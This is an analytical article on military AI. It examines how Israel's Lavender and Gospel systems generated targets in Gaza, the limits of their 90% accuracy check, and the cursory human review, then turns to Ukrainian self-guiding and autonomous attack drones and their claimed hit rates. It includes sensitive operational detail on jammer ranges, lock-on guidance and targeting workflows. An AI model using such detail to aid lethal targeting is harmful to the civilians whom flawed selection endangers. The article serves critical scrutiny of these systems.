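About two weeks into the war in Gaza, in October 2023, Israeli intelligence staff manually checked several hundred people whom a program called Lavender had marked as militants. They judged it to be right about 90% of the time, and the army then approved it for wide use. Unlike the US Air Force's testers in 2021, they did not know the right answers in advance and had to compare the program's output with other intelligence. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reported this in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew sister site Local Call, based on interviews with six intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies using AI to identify militants.

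The war began after militants led by Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing around 1,200 people and abducting 240. Abraham writes that in earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and officers spent a long time compiling evidence against each one. After the attack, the army decided that it could bomb any member of Hamas's military wing at home. The list of targets grew from a few dozen to tens of thousands, mostly junior men whom Israel had not routinely tracked. Officers could not compile evidence on that many people by hand, so they relied on software.

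### How the programs find targets

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender draws on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gives almost every one of them a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Officers choose the score above which a person counts as a target. Lavender's developers supplied data on known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. The program identified features these people shared and searched for the same features in everyone else. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Israel's signals intelligence division, Unit 8200, described a similar machine in a 2021 book. His examples of suspicious features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phone or address.

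Human Rights Watch (2024) identified Lavender's likely technique from a presentation by Unit 8200's head of AI, who it believes was describing either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. The technique, positive-unlabelled learning, uses labels only for known militants. Everyone else, whether civilian or unidentified militant, is unlabelled. Without a set of confirmed civilians, developers cannot directly measure how often the program flags civilians. They can leave some known militants out of the training data and count how many the program finds, which estimates recall for similar militants. To calculate precision, they would also need the total number of militants in Gaza, which they do not know.

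Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) looks for buildings and other physical targets. A Washington Post investigation of December 2024, republished by the NZ Herald, gives the fullest description. Gospel combines estimates from hundreds of smaller algorithms that search intercepted calls, satellite images and social networks. Developers trained one to search thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for a buried rocket. A former officer said that such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. An analyst vets each suggestion, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank, a stored list of coordinates. Human Rights Watch says Gospel's targets include tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and civilian structures that, according to intelligence analysts, the military bombs to shock the population into putting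 pressure on Hamas.

Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the machine produced 100 a day. That is about 730 times as many, but the figures don't show how many of the targets were real. By mid-December 2023 Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that the military credited Gospel with reducing civilian casualties and that critics called it unproven at best.

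NE Herald's *Lavender and Gospel* quotes an IDF statement that the goal for Gospel is a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. This measures agreement, so the match would reach 100% if tired analysts accepted every suggestion, even if the targets were no better.

The IDF had already used both kinds of tool in combat. It first used Gospel in 2021, during an 11-day war in Gaza. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* reports a talk in which "Colonel Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, said that his unit's tools had produced 200 new targets in that operation, including commanders of missile units. In 2023 the army used the programs on a far larger scale and applied Lavender to tens of thousands of junior militants, about whom it knew much less.

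### Civil defence workers in the training data

One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and fed in data on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. The training examples included civil defence workers. A program trained on such examples learns that a civil defence worker's pattern of calls is typical of a militant, and it gives high scores to other people who communicate in the same way. Developers who test the program against the same labels will not notice the problem, because every civil defence worker it flags counts as a correct result.

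The sources said that Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Better labels would help with the police officers but not with the phone users, because in those cases the program has attached a real militant's record to the wrong person.

The war probably made both problems worse. Frequent changes of phone and address may help to identify militants in peacetime. But on 13 October 2023 Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, and one source told Abraham that Palestinians change phones all the time in war. Behavior that used to be rare then became common in much of the population. If Lavender relied on such features, this would be a severe distribution shift, but outsiders do not know how much weight it gave them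 or whether its developers retrained it.

### The 90% sample

Abraham calls the result of the hand check 90% accuracy. Because the staff sampled only people whom Lavender had selected, the figure is its precision, the share of selected people who were correctly identified. The list held 37,000 people at its peak. With a 10% error rate, the army would have marked about 3,700 of them by mistake.

Abraham gives the sample size only as "several hundred", and the margin of error depends on the exact number. For a random sample of *n* people with an error rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / *n*).

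| People sampled | Likely error rate | Wrongly marked, out of 37,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6.6% to 13.4% | 2,400 to 5,000 |
| 500 | 7.4% to 12.6% | 2,700 to 4,700 |
| 900 | 8.0% to 12.0% | 3,000 to 4,400 |

With a sample of several hundred, chance alone would not change the result much, but the choice of threshold could change it more. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that the length of the list changed all the time, depending on "where you set the bar". He said that his unit attacked people with lower scores on days without enough targets, and that at the looser settings the machine flagged civil defence personnel and police officers.

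Suppose the staff took their sample when the list held 20,000 names, 2,000 of them wrong. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known militants less. If 30% of the next 17,000 names are wrong, that adds 5,100 mistakes, and the full list of 37,000 contains 7,100, or 19%. These numbers are invented, but a 90% result applies only to the threshold in force on the day of the sample, and Abraham does not report that threshold.

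It is also unclear what the staff counted as correct. Abraham's sources describe a check of each person's "affiliation with Hamas", which also ran Gaza's civil administration, but elsewhere he takes the 10% to be people outside the military wing. The IDF's rules allow strikes only on members of an armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and on people who take a direct part in the fighting. If the staff accepted any tie to Hamas, and one in ten of the people they approved was a policeman or a clerk, precision for lawful targets would be 81%, with about 7,000 mistakes on the full list. Abraham told The New Yorker, in *Inside Israel's Bombing Campaign in Gaza* (2024), that he still did not know how many of the wrongly marked people were police officers or journalists.

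The staff had no ground truth to settle such cases. They were judging junior men whom Israel had not tracked, and they presumably relied on the same intercepted calls and phone records that Lavender had processed. If a militant had passed his phone to his brother, the checker and the program could easily have made the same mistake.

The sample cannot be used to measure recall, because nobody examined the people Lavender had not selected. With 90% precision, a list of 37,000 contains 33,300 militants. In +972 Magazine's podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham recounts that one of his sources supposed there were 40,000 militants in all. In that case, Lavender's recall was 83%. If there were 60,000, it was 56%. If there were only 30,000, precision across the whole list must have been below 90%, because the list could not have contained 33,300 militants. Recall still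 affected civilians indirectly, because officers who want to find more of the militants lower the threshold. B. said that his superiors shouted at his unit for more targets.

Despite these faults, checking a sample was sensible, and it was more than many armed forces are known to have done. If the sources are right, the army erred by treating the result as a reason to stop checking.

### Twenty seconds a name

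Before the approval, Lavender was an auxiliary tool. Afterwards, according to Abraham's sources, officers did not have to ask why the machine had marked someone or look at the underlying intelligence. For junior militants, the only required identity check was that the target was male, since Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings. B. could usually tell the target's sex from a voice. He spent about 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day, and said that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Officers then separately assessed how many civilians a strike might kill.

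Checking for a male voice catches an error only when the wrongly marked person is a woman. If 370 of the 3,700 wrongly marked people were women, removing them would raise precision from 90% to about 91% and leave the other 3,330 on the list. B. explained that officers had checked more carefully at first and stopped once they saw that the program was mostly right. This resembles automation bias, except that, by his account, the army had made relying on the program its procedure.

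At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The Post reports that the army's "target factory" had about 300 soldiers working around the clock early in the war, and that vetting a recommendation took between three minutes and five hours. Spending an hour on each name would have taken 300 people about 15 eight-hour shifts. The real time would have been longer, since not all of them vetted names and they also had Gospel's targets to examine. Even so, it seems the army could have checked the whole list properly within a couple of months if it had been willing to strike more slowly.

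The officers who defended the procedure thought the army could not accept the delay. One told Abraham that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant, so the army accepts the program's margin of error and the resulting civilian deaths. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He could be right, but testing his claim would require an error rate for lists that grieving soldiers compiled by hand, and none is public. Even if he is right, that would not justify dropping the human check, since the army could have used the program and the analysts together.

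The Post found a similar decline in checking. Before the war, soldiers needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction. According to two people, the army cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration, and another person confirmed that at certain times the target only had to be male. Senior commanders could not easily make up for this because the reports they received did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from a human source's.

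Practice varied between units. Some junior officers told Abraham that they found the rule outrageous and checked more than it required.

### The military's denial

The IDF told The Guardian in April 2024 that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". The IDF (2024) published a longer statement that June and last updated it in October 2026. Under the rules it describes, an analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides on the strike after weighing the expected harm to civilians in that case. The rules also forbid treating a person's inclusion in the database as sufficient proof. The statement gives no error rate and does not mention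 the sample.

Colonel Yoav's talk at Tel Aviv University in 2023 is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial. He said that one of his unit's most significant tools "knows how to locate dangerous people" using a list of people already incriminated. A slide Abraham obtained from the talk showed the program rating other Palestinians by their similarity to known militants, which amounts to predicting who is a militant. The IDF may be distinguishing between a database called Lavender and a separate model that scores the people in it, but it has not mentioned such a model in its statements.

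The accounts of human review are easier to reconcile, though only partly. The IDF mostly describes what its rules require, and the officers describe what they did, so both could be true if units broke the rules. But Abraham's sources say the army itself authorised the shortcuts, which contradicts the IDF's claim that analysts always make the identification.

The anonymous testimony probably underrepresents officers who were content with the system. All six officers had used programs like Lavender, but Abraham told The New Yorker that most of them talked to him because they knew his critical views and had criticisms of their own. But B. gave the most damaging details while defending the statistical approach, so he is less likely to have invented them to discredit it. Israeli military censors also had to vet the article. Their clearance does not confirm its claims, and they may have removed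 details that Israeli law forbids journalists to reveal.

On the podcast, Abraham said he wants at least three sources for a claim when he has only testimony, and often has four or five. The Post's reporting supports him on the scores, the reduced corroboration and the male-only check, although the two sets of anonymous sources may overlap. It does not mention the 90% sample, so that claim has less support. Four officers gave Abraham the figure of about 37,000, while the 20-second figure comes mainly from B.

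The officers also disagree about how long this went on. One, whom Abraham calls E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which is hard to reconcile with an approval granted two weeks into the war. Others describe a list that grew for weeks. Nobody has established how many of the 37,000 the army actually attacked, so 3,700 is the number of people wrongly marked, not the number killed. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them. That is true, but the evidence for a scoring program and for cursory checks early in the war is now considerably stronger than the evidence against them.

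Lawyers disagree with the IDF even about the method. Human Rights Watch points out that the laws of war presume a person is a civilian, whereas a program like Lavender builds a presumption of guilt from other people's behaviour. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found Lavender in violation of humanitarian law.

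### Finding the house and counting the people inside

To find people on the list, the army used a program called "Where's Daddy?", which tracked their phones and alerted an officer when one of them entered a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses such a tool and warned that phone location is not accurate enough to show that a given person is in a given building. B. said that most of Lavender's errors occurred when militants had given their phones to a son, an older brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home.

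Even a correct alert could be out of date. One officer described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. By the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., he had moved his family elsewhere, and two other families with children were in the building. Another officer said he had attacked houses many times when the target was out. The 90% sample did not cover whether targets were at home when their houses were bombed. The officers gave no rate for this, but assuming that the target was at home in 80% of strikes and the list was right 90% of the time, only 72% of strikes would have had a real militant in the house.

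Another program estimated how many civilians a strike would kill. Abraham explains that it took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had left. If half had left, a house with ten residents counted as having five. To save time, the army did not watch the houses to check the estimates.

The average number of people per house can be right while the estimate for every house is wrong. For example, if 100 houses have ten residents each and three quarters of the people leave, 250 remain, and the program assigns 2.5 to every house. But if the 250 crowd into ten houses for safety, those ten hold 25 people each and the other 90 are empty. "Where's Daddy?" made the error worse by sending its alert when a man came home. His family is also most likely to be there then, so the houses that the army bombed were probably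 fuller than average.

A soldier told the Post that his unit had to apply a similar formula to about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts divided the number of phones connecting to a nearby tower by the number of people who were supposed to live in the district. If the result was 25% or less, the display turned green and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The count missed children without phones and people with dead phone batteries. Human Rights Watch found data that the IDF had apparently posted online by mistake. Its population figures for 620 blocks of Gaza matched a ten-year-old census.

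The army's limits on civilian deaths mattered more than any of these programs. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. B. recalled that the limit fell to five for a time and then rose again. If each strike killed its target and five civilians, ten strikes on a list with 90% precision would kill nine militants and 51 civilians, including the man marked by mistake. Civilians would make up 85% of the dead, compared with 83% if the list were perfect.

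That happens to match a figure from a later investigation by Abraham, who reported that an Israeli intelligence database implied 83% of Gaza's dead were civilians. The database covers deaths from all causes in the war, not just from Lavender's strikes. As the example shows, such a figure cannot be turned into an error rate for the program.

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The officers' account partly supports his argument. They say each person on the list had an individual score, but the number of civilians who could be killed along with that person was fixed in advance for a whole category of targets. The IDF denies setting such limits by category.

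### After the strike

In earlier wars, after an attack on a person, Israeli intelligence checked whether he had been killed and how many civilians had died, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. According to Abraham's sources, the army dropped this battle damage assessment for people whom AI had marked as junior militants, again to save time, but kept it for senior commanders. For junior targets, the air force reported whether the building had collapsed, but the officers often did not know whether the target was dead, let alone whether he had been a militant.

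Without assessments, the strikes could not have shown that Lavender had "proven itself", as B. said it had. They could produce at most a hit rate against buildings, so the early sample remained the only measurement of whether the targets were the right people. If intelligence staff had examined even 300 of the strikes at random, they would have had a second estimate, which would also have included cases where the phone was wrong or the house was empty.

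The army could change its software quickly. Colonel Yoav said that his unit updated the system about 150 times during the 2021 operation, or nearly 14 times a day. It is unclear whether any of these changes corrected mistakes about people. The IDF writes that the staff who maintain Lavender regularly update the database and verify its data. Neither the IDF nor Abraham's officers describe a way to correct the model after a wrongful strike, and if nobody assessed a strike, the army had no record of a mistake to learn from.

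Abraham's sources give other reasons why the mass targeting of junior militants ended, including American pressure and a wish to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. The bombing had also destroyed or damaged most of Gaza's homes and displaced nearly everyone, so a system that linked people to houses was no longer much use.

### Other Israeli tools

Some of the other programs were also older than the war. Fire Factory, which analyses data to plan air strikes quickly, was first used in combat in 2021, according to IEMed (2025), a yearbook on the Mediterranean region. The Post names several more, including Flow, which lets soldiers query various datasets, and Hunter, an app that gives troops in the field direct access to intelligence.

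The Post also describes custom-built facial recognition, which soldiers used early in the war to compare real-time photographs of people in their homes with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, but they showed only who a person was, and some soldiers worried that nobody was checking whether that person was still an active member.

At least one audit examined AI software for processing Arabic and found that it misinterpreted important slang and was less accurate than a human officer. Hamas members often used *batikh*, watermelon, as a code word for a bomb, and one system could not distinguish these conversations from ones about fruit. In the years before the war, Unit 8200 had cut its Arabic specialists, the people best placed to notice such mistakes.

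In an investigation published by Fortune (2025), the Associated Press found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology "skyrocketed" after the Hamas attack in October 2023. It calls the recent wars a leading instance of American commercial models being used in active warfare, although their makers did not originally develop them for life-and-death decisions. In 2025 Abraham and colleagues reported that Unit 8200 stored a vast collection of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, and that officers used the calls to plan air strikes. Microsoft confirmed the storage and cut off the unit's access to the technology involved.

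## Self-guiding attack drones in Ukraine

With most AI-equipped attack drones in Ukraine, a soldier picks the target and software flies the drone into it. In Gaza, by contrast, software suggested whom or what to attack, and people carried out the strike.

The usual weapon is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with four rotors and an explosive charge, which the pilot steers using live video from its camera. Ukraine made more than 1.5 million of them in 2024, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Both armies use jammers to drown out the radio signals between pilot and drone. A portable jammer beside a tank or gun covers a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so pilots often lose contact in the last seconds of an attack. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends, and Ukraine's jammers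 frequently interfere with its own drones. Terminal guidance lets the drone finish the attack without the pilot.

### From lock-on to impact

CSIS describes how a pilot uses the VGI-9, one of the most common guidance systems. Before the mission the pilot enters a PIN code, without which an enemy who captures the drone cannot use its targeting function. The screen shows the live video, an enlarged view in one corner and the strength of enemy jamming. If the signal fails on the way, a cruise control mode holds the drone's altitude, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming. After finding a target and confirming it by eye, the pilot switches on the lock, and the drone dives at the selected point. While the link lasts, the pilot can still adjust the drone's course, for example towards the thinnest armour on a tank.

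The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a similar module from a camera and a small computer for $50 to $100. When the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target. One algorithm follows the target in the video while another controls the flight. A neural network keeps refining the target's outline as it moves. All of this runs on the drone, so radio jamming does not interrupt it.

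A tracker can follow a truck without recognizing it as one, by finding the same patch of the picture in each new frame. With this kind of guidance, called "pixel lock", identifying the target is entirely the pilot's job. *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (The New York Times, 2025) describes a test that its reporter watched, run by NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian company. When the test pilot turned the drone's camera towards the van he was sitting in, the software briefly gave him the option to lock on to the van too, and he steered away.

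### Drones that select their own targets

Target recognition software, like Project Maven's models, must be able to recognise a truck. The Ukrainian company ZIR System sells a module the size of a bar of soap that recognises objects from 1 km away, including infantry, artillery, tanks, trucks, minivans and civilian cars. If the module highlights a tank and the pilot approves the attack, the pilot has still selected the target. The US Department of Defense defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

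As of late 2026, lock-on guidance is in daily use in Ukraine, while target selection without a person seems to be in trials. The New York Times reported in December 2025 that no publicly known drone in the war automated every step of a mission, although the company X-Drone had trained software to search for a stationary object, such as an oil tank, and hit it without a pilot. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of later New York Times reporting, states that both armies had until then used machine vision at scale only for the final approach. UNN's *Without GPS and Constant Communication* (2026), a news agency report from September, states that AI still could not fully replace the operator.

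Mykhailo Fedorov, who ran Ukraine's drone programme as digital minister and later became defence minister, told Resilience Media that he wanted machine vision and AI on "100%" of front-line drones. In *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov*, he said the priority was for drones to reach their targets after the link fails, with automated missions to follow. Shortly after losing his post in July 2026, he spoke about a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio connection to a pilot. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) reports that Ukraine had tested the drone in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it.

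The only evidence that Ukrainian drones of this kind have killed soldiers is the account of one manufacturer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He told New Scientist that in a 2024 test, Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut in what he called "Terminator mode", in which nobody could watch the video or call the drones back. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* retells his account, in which pilots then flew other drones over the area and found that the ten had hit a couple of soldiers and one truck. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the story as unconfirmed. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the test.

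If his account is right, the inspection was a basic battle damage assessment, which is more than the Israeli army did for its junior targets. But three hits from ten drones are consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and the inspection could not show what the drones had flown past. Kokhanovskyy said of the drone that "everything it sees will be killed", so civilians' safety depended on whoever chose the area.

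Air defence is automating faster. In June 2026 a Ukrainian interceptor shot down a Shahed, a long-range Russian attack drone, in a combat trial in the Kharkiv region. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reports that the interceptor automated 95% of the engagement and the operator only had to click once. The 95% measures how much of the work the machine did, not its accuracy. An interceptor is an easier case than a ground-attack drone because there are far fewer civilian objects in the sky over a war zone than on the roads.

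### From the workshop to the front

According to CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, Ukraine's defence ministry set up an office in 2023 to cut the time it takes to bring a weapon into service from more than two years to about 45 days. A company with a finished drone applies through the website of a state start-up fund, and ministry staff review the application against the armed forces' tactical and technical requirements. Approval allows the ministry to buy the drone and troops to use it. The government also dropped a requirement for clearance by the Security Service. The ministry treats guidance modules as separate products, so it can buy them on their own and fit them to different drones.

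In the first nine months of 2024, Ukraine approved 140 drone designs and configurations, or about one every two days. Neither CSIS study lists the trials that a drone must pass or mentions a minimum score for recognising targets. Even a careful test that fits into 45 days would cover only one season. A recognition model that passed in July would not have been tested in snow, which halved Maven's score for finding tanks.

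Companies with an earlier-stage product can turn to Brave1, a state platform that started in 2023. If a project passes a review by defence experts, Brave1 can offer military advice, testing opportunities and a grant. By September 2024 it had awarded 299 grants totalling $6.5 million, an average of about $22,000, which would not pay for much independent testing.

NORDA spent much of 2024 testing a prototype of its guidance module, Underdog, first against stationary objects and then, after many updates, against moving ones. Early modules could guide a drone over the last 400 metres, and by summer 2025 the fifth version of the software could do so over the last 2,000 metres. By then NORDA had given modules to FPV teams at the front, who sent back comments. By the end of 2025 it had supplied more than 50,000 modules.

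The New York Times describes one of the company's own trials, in which an unarmed drone locked on to a black SUV driving along fields in western Ukraine, from less than a mile away. The drone dived at the SUV repeatedly for half an hour, whatever the driver did, and the pilot took back control each time just before impact. As the newspaper points out, it was an easy developmental test. The SUV drove slowly in daylight, with no trees or power lines in the way and no other car for the software to confuse it with. The trial showed that the tracker could follow a lone vehicle in the open, but not how often the lock would jump to another car in traffic.

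Drones face harder conditions at the front, where combat serves as the operational test. Engineers work in workshops and repair vans close to the fighting, watch how their products perform and change them quickly. Soldiers can also buy weapons through an online marketplace, which Fedorov promoted. The marketplace rewards makers whose drones the troops find useful, but makers can't learn from it about mistakes that the troops never discover.

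Executives told CSIS that Russian forces used to need a month or more to adapt to a Ukrainian innovation and may now need as little as two or three days. At that pace, equipment would no longer work by the time it passed a two-year test programme, and a hit rate measured at the front could be out of date within a week.

### The choice not to regulate

Ukraine's government has deliberately left military AI unregulated. The Ministry of Digital Transformation, which is responsible for AI policy, stated in a white paper that it did not intend to propose rules for AI in defence. It offers civilian companies recommendations and voluntary codes of conduct to prepare them for later legislation. CSIS considers this permissive approach one reason Ukrainian military AI developed so fast. Ukrainian law also does not define autonomous weapons, and soldiers often call any uncrewed drone "autonomous".

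UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed news site, reported in August 2026 that the defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages. It also reported that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. The prohibition is hard to reconcile with Fedorov's account of the strikes in Crimea, unless the ministry exempts trials. Ukraine is a party to Additional Protocol I, so it must conduct a legal review of any new weapon before using it, whether or not it has a law on AI.

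A country that is short of soldiers and under daily attack has a strong case against heavy regulation, but measuring a recognition model's errors need not take long. The defence ministry keeps a separate set of labelled pictures for testing such models, including pictures of tanks under nets and in bushes. It could require every maker to run its model on this set and report precision and recall before sale, which would add little to the 45 days.

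### Hit rates with and without guidance

The best-known figures come from CSIS's study of autonomous warfare. In interviews, people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that self-guidance raises the success rate of a drone attack from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS did not measure the rates itself. Frontliner's *AI soldier*, an article on a Ukrainian news site, claims an increase from 30% to 80% without naming a source.

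| Success rate | Who gave it | Number of flights | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15% for most small, cheap FPV drones; 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | Front-line operators, to CSIS | Not stated | Successful missions |
| 10–20% without guidance; 70–80% with it | Military organisations and companies, to CSIS | Not stated | Successful engagements |
| 30% before computer vision; 80% after | Frontliner, no source named | Not stated | Successful strikes |
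| Up to 95% for interceptors with AI assistance | UNITED24 Media, in a photo caption | Not stated | "Success" |

None of these rates measures whether the target was correctly identified. CSIS explains that operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit the tank or trench but not necessarily a weak point. If the pilot locks on to an inflatable tank and the drone strikes it, that also counts as a hit. If 100 drones dive, 75 hit, and one in five of the pilots locked on to a decoy, only about 60 of the hits damage a real target.

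The figures may also leave out drones lost before they reach a target, since CSIS calls both the 10–20% and the 70–80% a "target engagement success rate". For example, if 40 of 100 guided drones crashed or lost their way before anyone could lock on to a target, and 75% of the other 60 hit, the success rate would be 75% per engagement but 45% per launch.

CSIS's numbers also imply different gains. CSIS concludes that guidance makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, which fits a rise from 20% to 70%. A rise from 10% to 80% would make it eight times as likely. CSIS also writes that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. If each drone succeeds with probability *p*, an attack takes 1/*p* drones on average, so eight or nine drones correspond to a success rate of 11% to 13%. Compared with highly skilled pilots, who succeed 30% to 50% of the time, the gain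 is only a factor of 1.4 to 2.7.

Much of the benefit may therefore come from making an ordinary pilot as good as an expert. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. A captain in Ukraine's Khartia Brigade and other technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Both accounts can be right if a skilled pilot outperforms the software when the signal is clear but does worse than it once the signal is gone.

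Frontliner's claim is less plausible because it applies to Ukraine's forces as a whole. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. If those 10,000 succeeded 80% of the time and the rest 30%, the average success rate would be 30.25%. With ten times as many AI-enhanced drones, it would still be only 32.5%. At the end of 2025, drones under full human control were still far more common.

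Still, guidance probably helps a lot. The mechanism makes sense, people from different organisations gave similar figures, and the army keeps buying the modules. A unit could measure the benefit by handing out drones with and without the module at random and recording every launch. If the module really raises success from 15% to 75%, about a dozen flights of each kind would usually be enough to show it. Confirming a rise from 50%, the rate for skilled pilots, to 75% would take about 60 of each. An army that flies more than a million drones a year could run this test in a few days.

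### Decoys, nets and missed targets

Much less public data exists on recognition software than on guidance. CSIS writes in its study's summary that AI counters decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but later lists both among the most pressing problems for recognition and reports that precision falls in the complex conditions of real war. Fog, rain, snow and darkness make the sensors less effective, and densely built areas make recognition harder for both algorithms and trained operators.

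These statements may describe different moments. A model just trained on pictures of a new decoy can spot it better than a tired soldier can, until the enemy changes the decoy. CSIS stresses that developers have to keep retraining their models on fresh footage for this reason. It quotes a false positive rate of 1.6% for Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for approaching drones and missiles, but gives neither precision nor recall for any attack drone. Developers of attack drones give range and speed instead. ZIR's module, for instance, can reportedly hit a target moving at 64 km/h to within about 90 cm, but that doesn't show how often it picks the wrong target.

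A missed tank is mainly a lost opportunity when a pilot picks the target, but if a drone attacks the first thing it recognises, missed targets also increase the danger to civilians. In a hypothetical area with 5 hidden military trucks and 40 civilian cars, software that recognises 90% of the trucks and wrongly flags 5% of the cars will make on average 4.5 correct flags and 2 wrong ones, so about 31% of its flags are wrong. If nets and branches reduce that 90% to 40%, it will average 2 correct flags and 2 wrong ones, so half are wrong. The software still wrongly flags 5% of the cars, but the drone is more likely to attack one because it flies past more of the trucks.

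### What the pilot can check before and after lock-on

Soldiers and manufacturers both say that with ordinary terminal guidance, a person decides to attack. In 2025, a Ukrainian pilot known as Lipa attacked a warehouse near the Russian border that an enemy drone team seemed to have moved into. Jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones. His navigator, Bober, checked the camera's view and then a digital map before agreeing that it was the right building. Lipa switched on the guidance, the link failed during the dive, and the drone hit an outside wall. Another drone filmed the explosion, but the soldiers could not tell whether they had hurt anyone.

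This was a reasonable review, with two people, two sources of information and the option not to attack. It suited a building, which does not move. A pilot attacking a moving vehicle has less time, and often a worse picture because many FPV drones still use cheap analogue video with poor resolution. CSIS also reports that the signal can lag by two to three seconds. A car at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres in that time.

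After lock-on, the pilot can abort only while the link works. In NORDA's trial the pilot broke off every dive by taking back control, which he could not have done under jamming. At 100 km/h, a drone takes about 11 seconds to cross the 300 metres that a portable jammer covers. If the pilot locks on from 2,000 metres and loses the signal at once, the drone flies alone for 72 seconds. In that time a civilian could walk up to the target, or a soldier could start to surrender, and nobody could stop the attack. A longer lock-on range, which makers advertise as an improvement, helps the drone hit its target, but it also forces the pilot to identify the target from further away and extends the time in which nobody can correct a mistake.

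The defence ministry's rule that a person must verify the target in the final stages is difficult to apply, because nobody can do so if the link has failed by then. The rule makes sense only if lock-on counts as verification.

Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a "human in the loop" is "a nonsensical argument", because operators come under pressure to defer to the machine. His claim seems too strong for pixel lock, since the pilot has to find the target before the software does anything. It fits better when recognition software proposes the target. Kuzakov and Martyshchenko's *Found It, Hit It*, a report for Radio Svoboda, quotes someone praising AI that can mark a target a kilometre away with a square even if "you" cannot see it. A pilot who approves a target they cannot see is trusting the software's identification,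 as Israeli officers did with Lavender.

### Mistakes on the public record

CSIS describes no case in which a locked-on drone hit friendly troops, a civilian or the wrong vehicle. With tens of thousands of modules at the front, this has probably happened. Such a mistake could easily go unreported, because the drone destroys itself, its video often ends before impact, and the army that fired it has little reason to publicize the error. NORDA's software let a drone lock on to its own pilot's van, so avoiding friendly fire depends on soldiers knowing where their comrades are. Ukraine's deputy commander-in-chief has named friend-or-foe identification among the areas where the armed forces need better technology.

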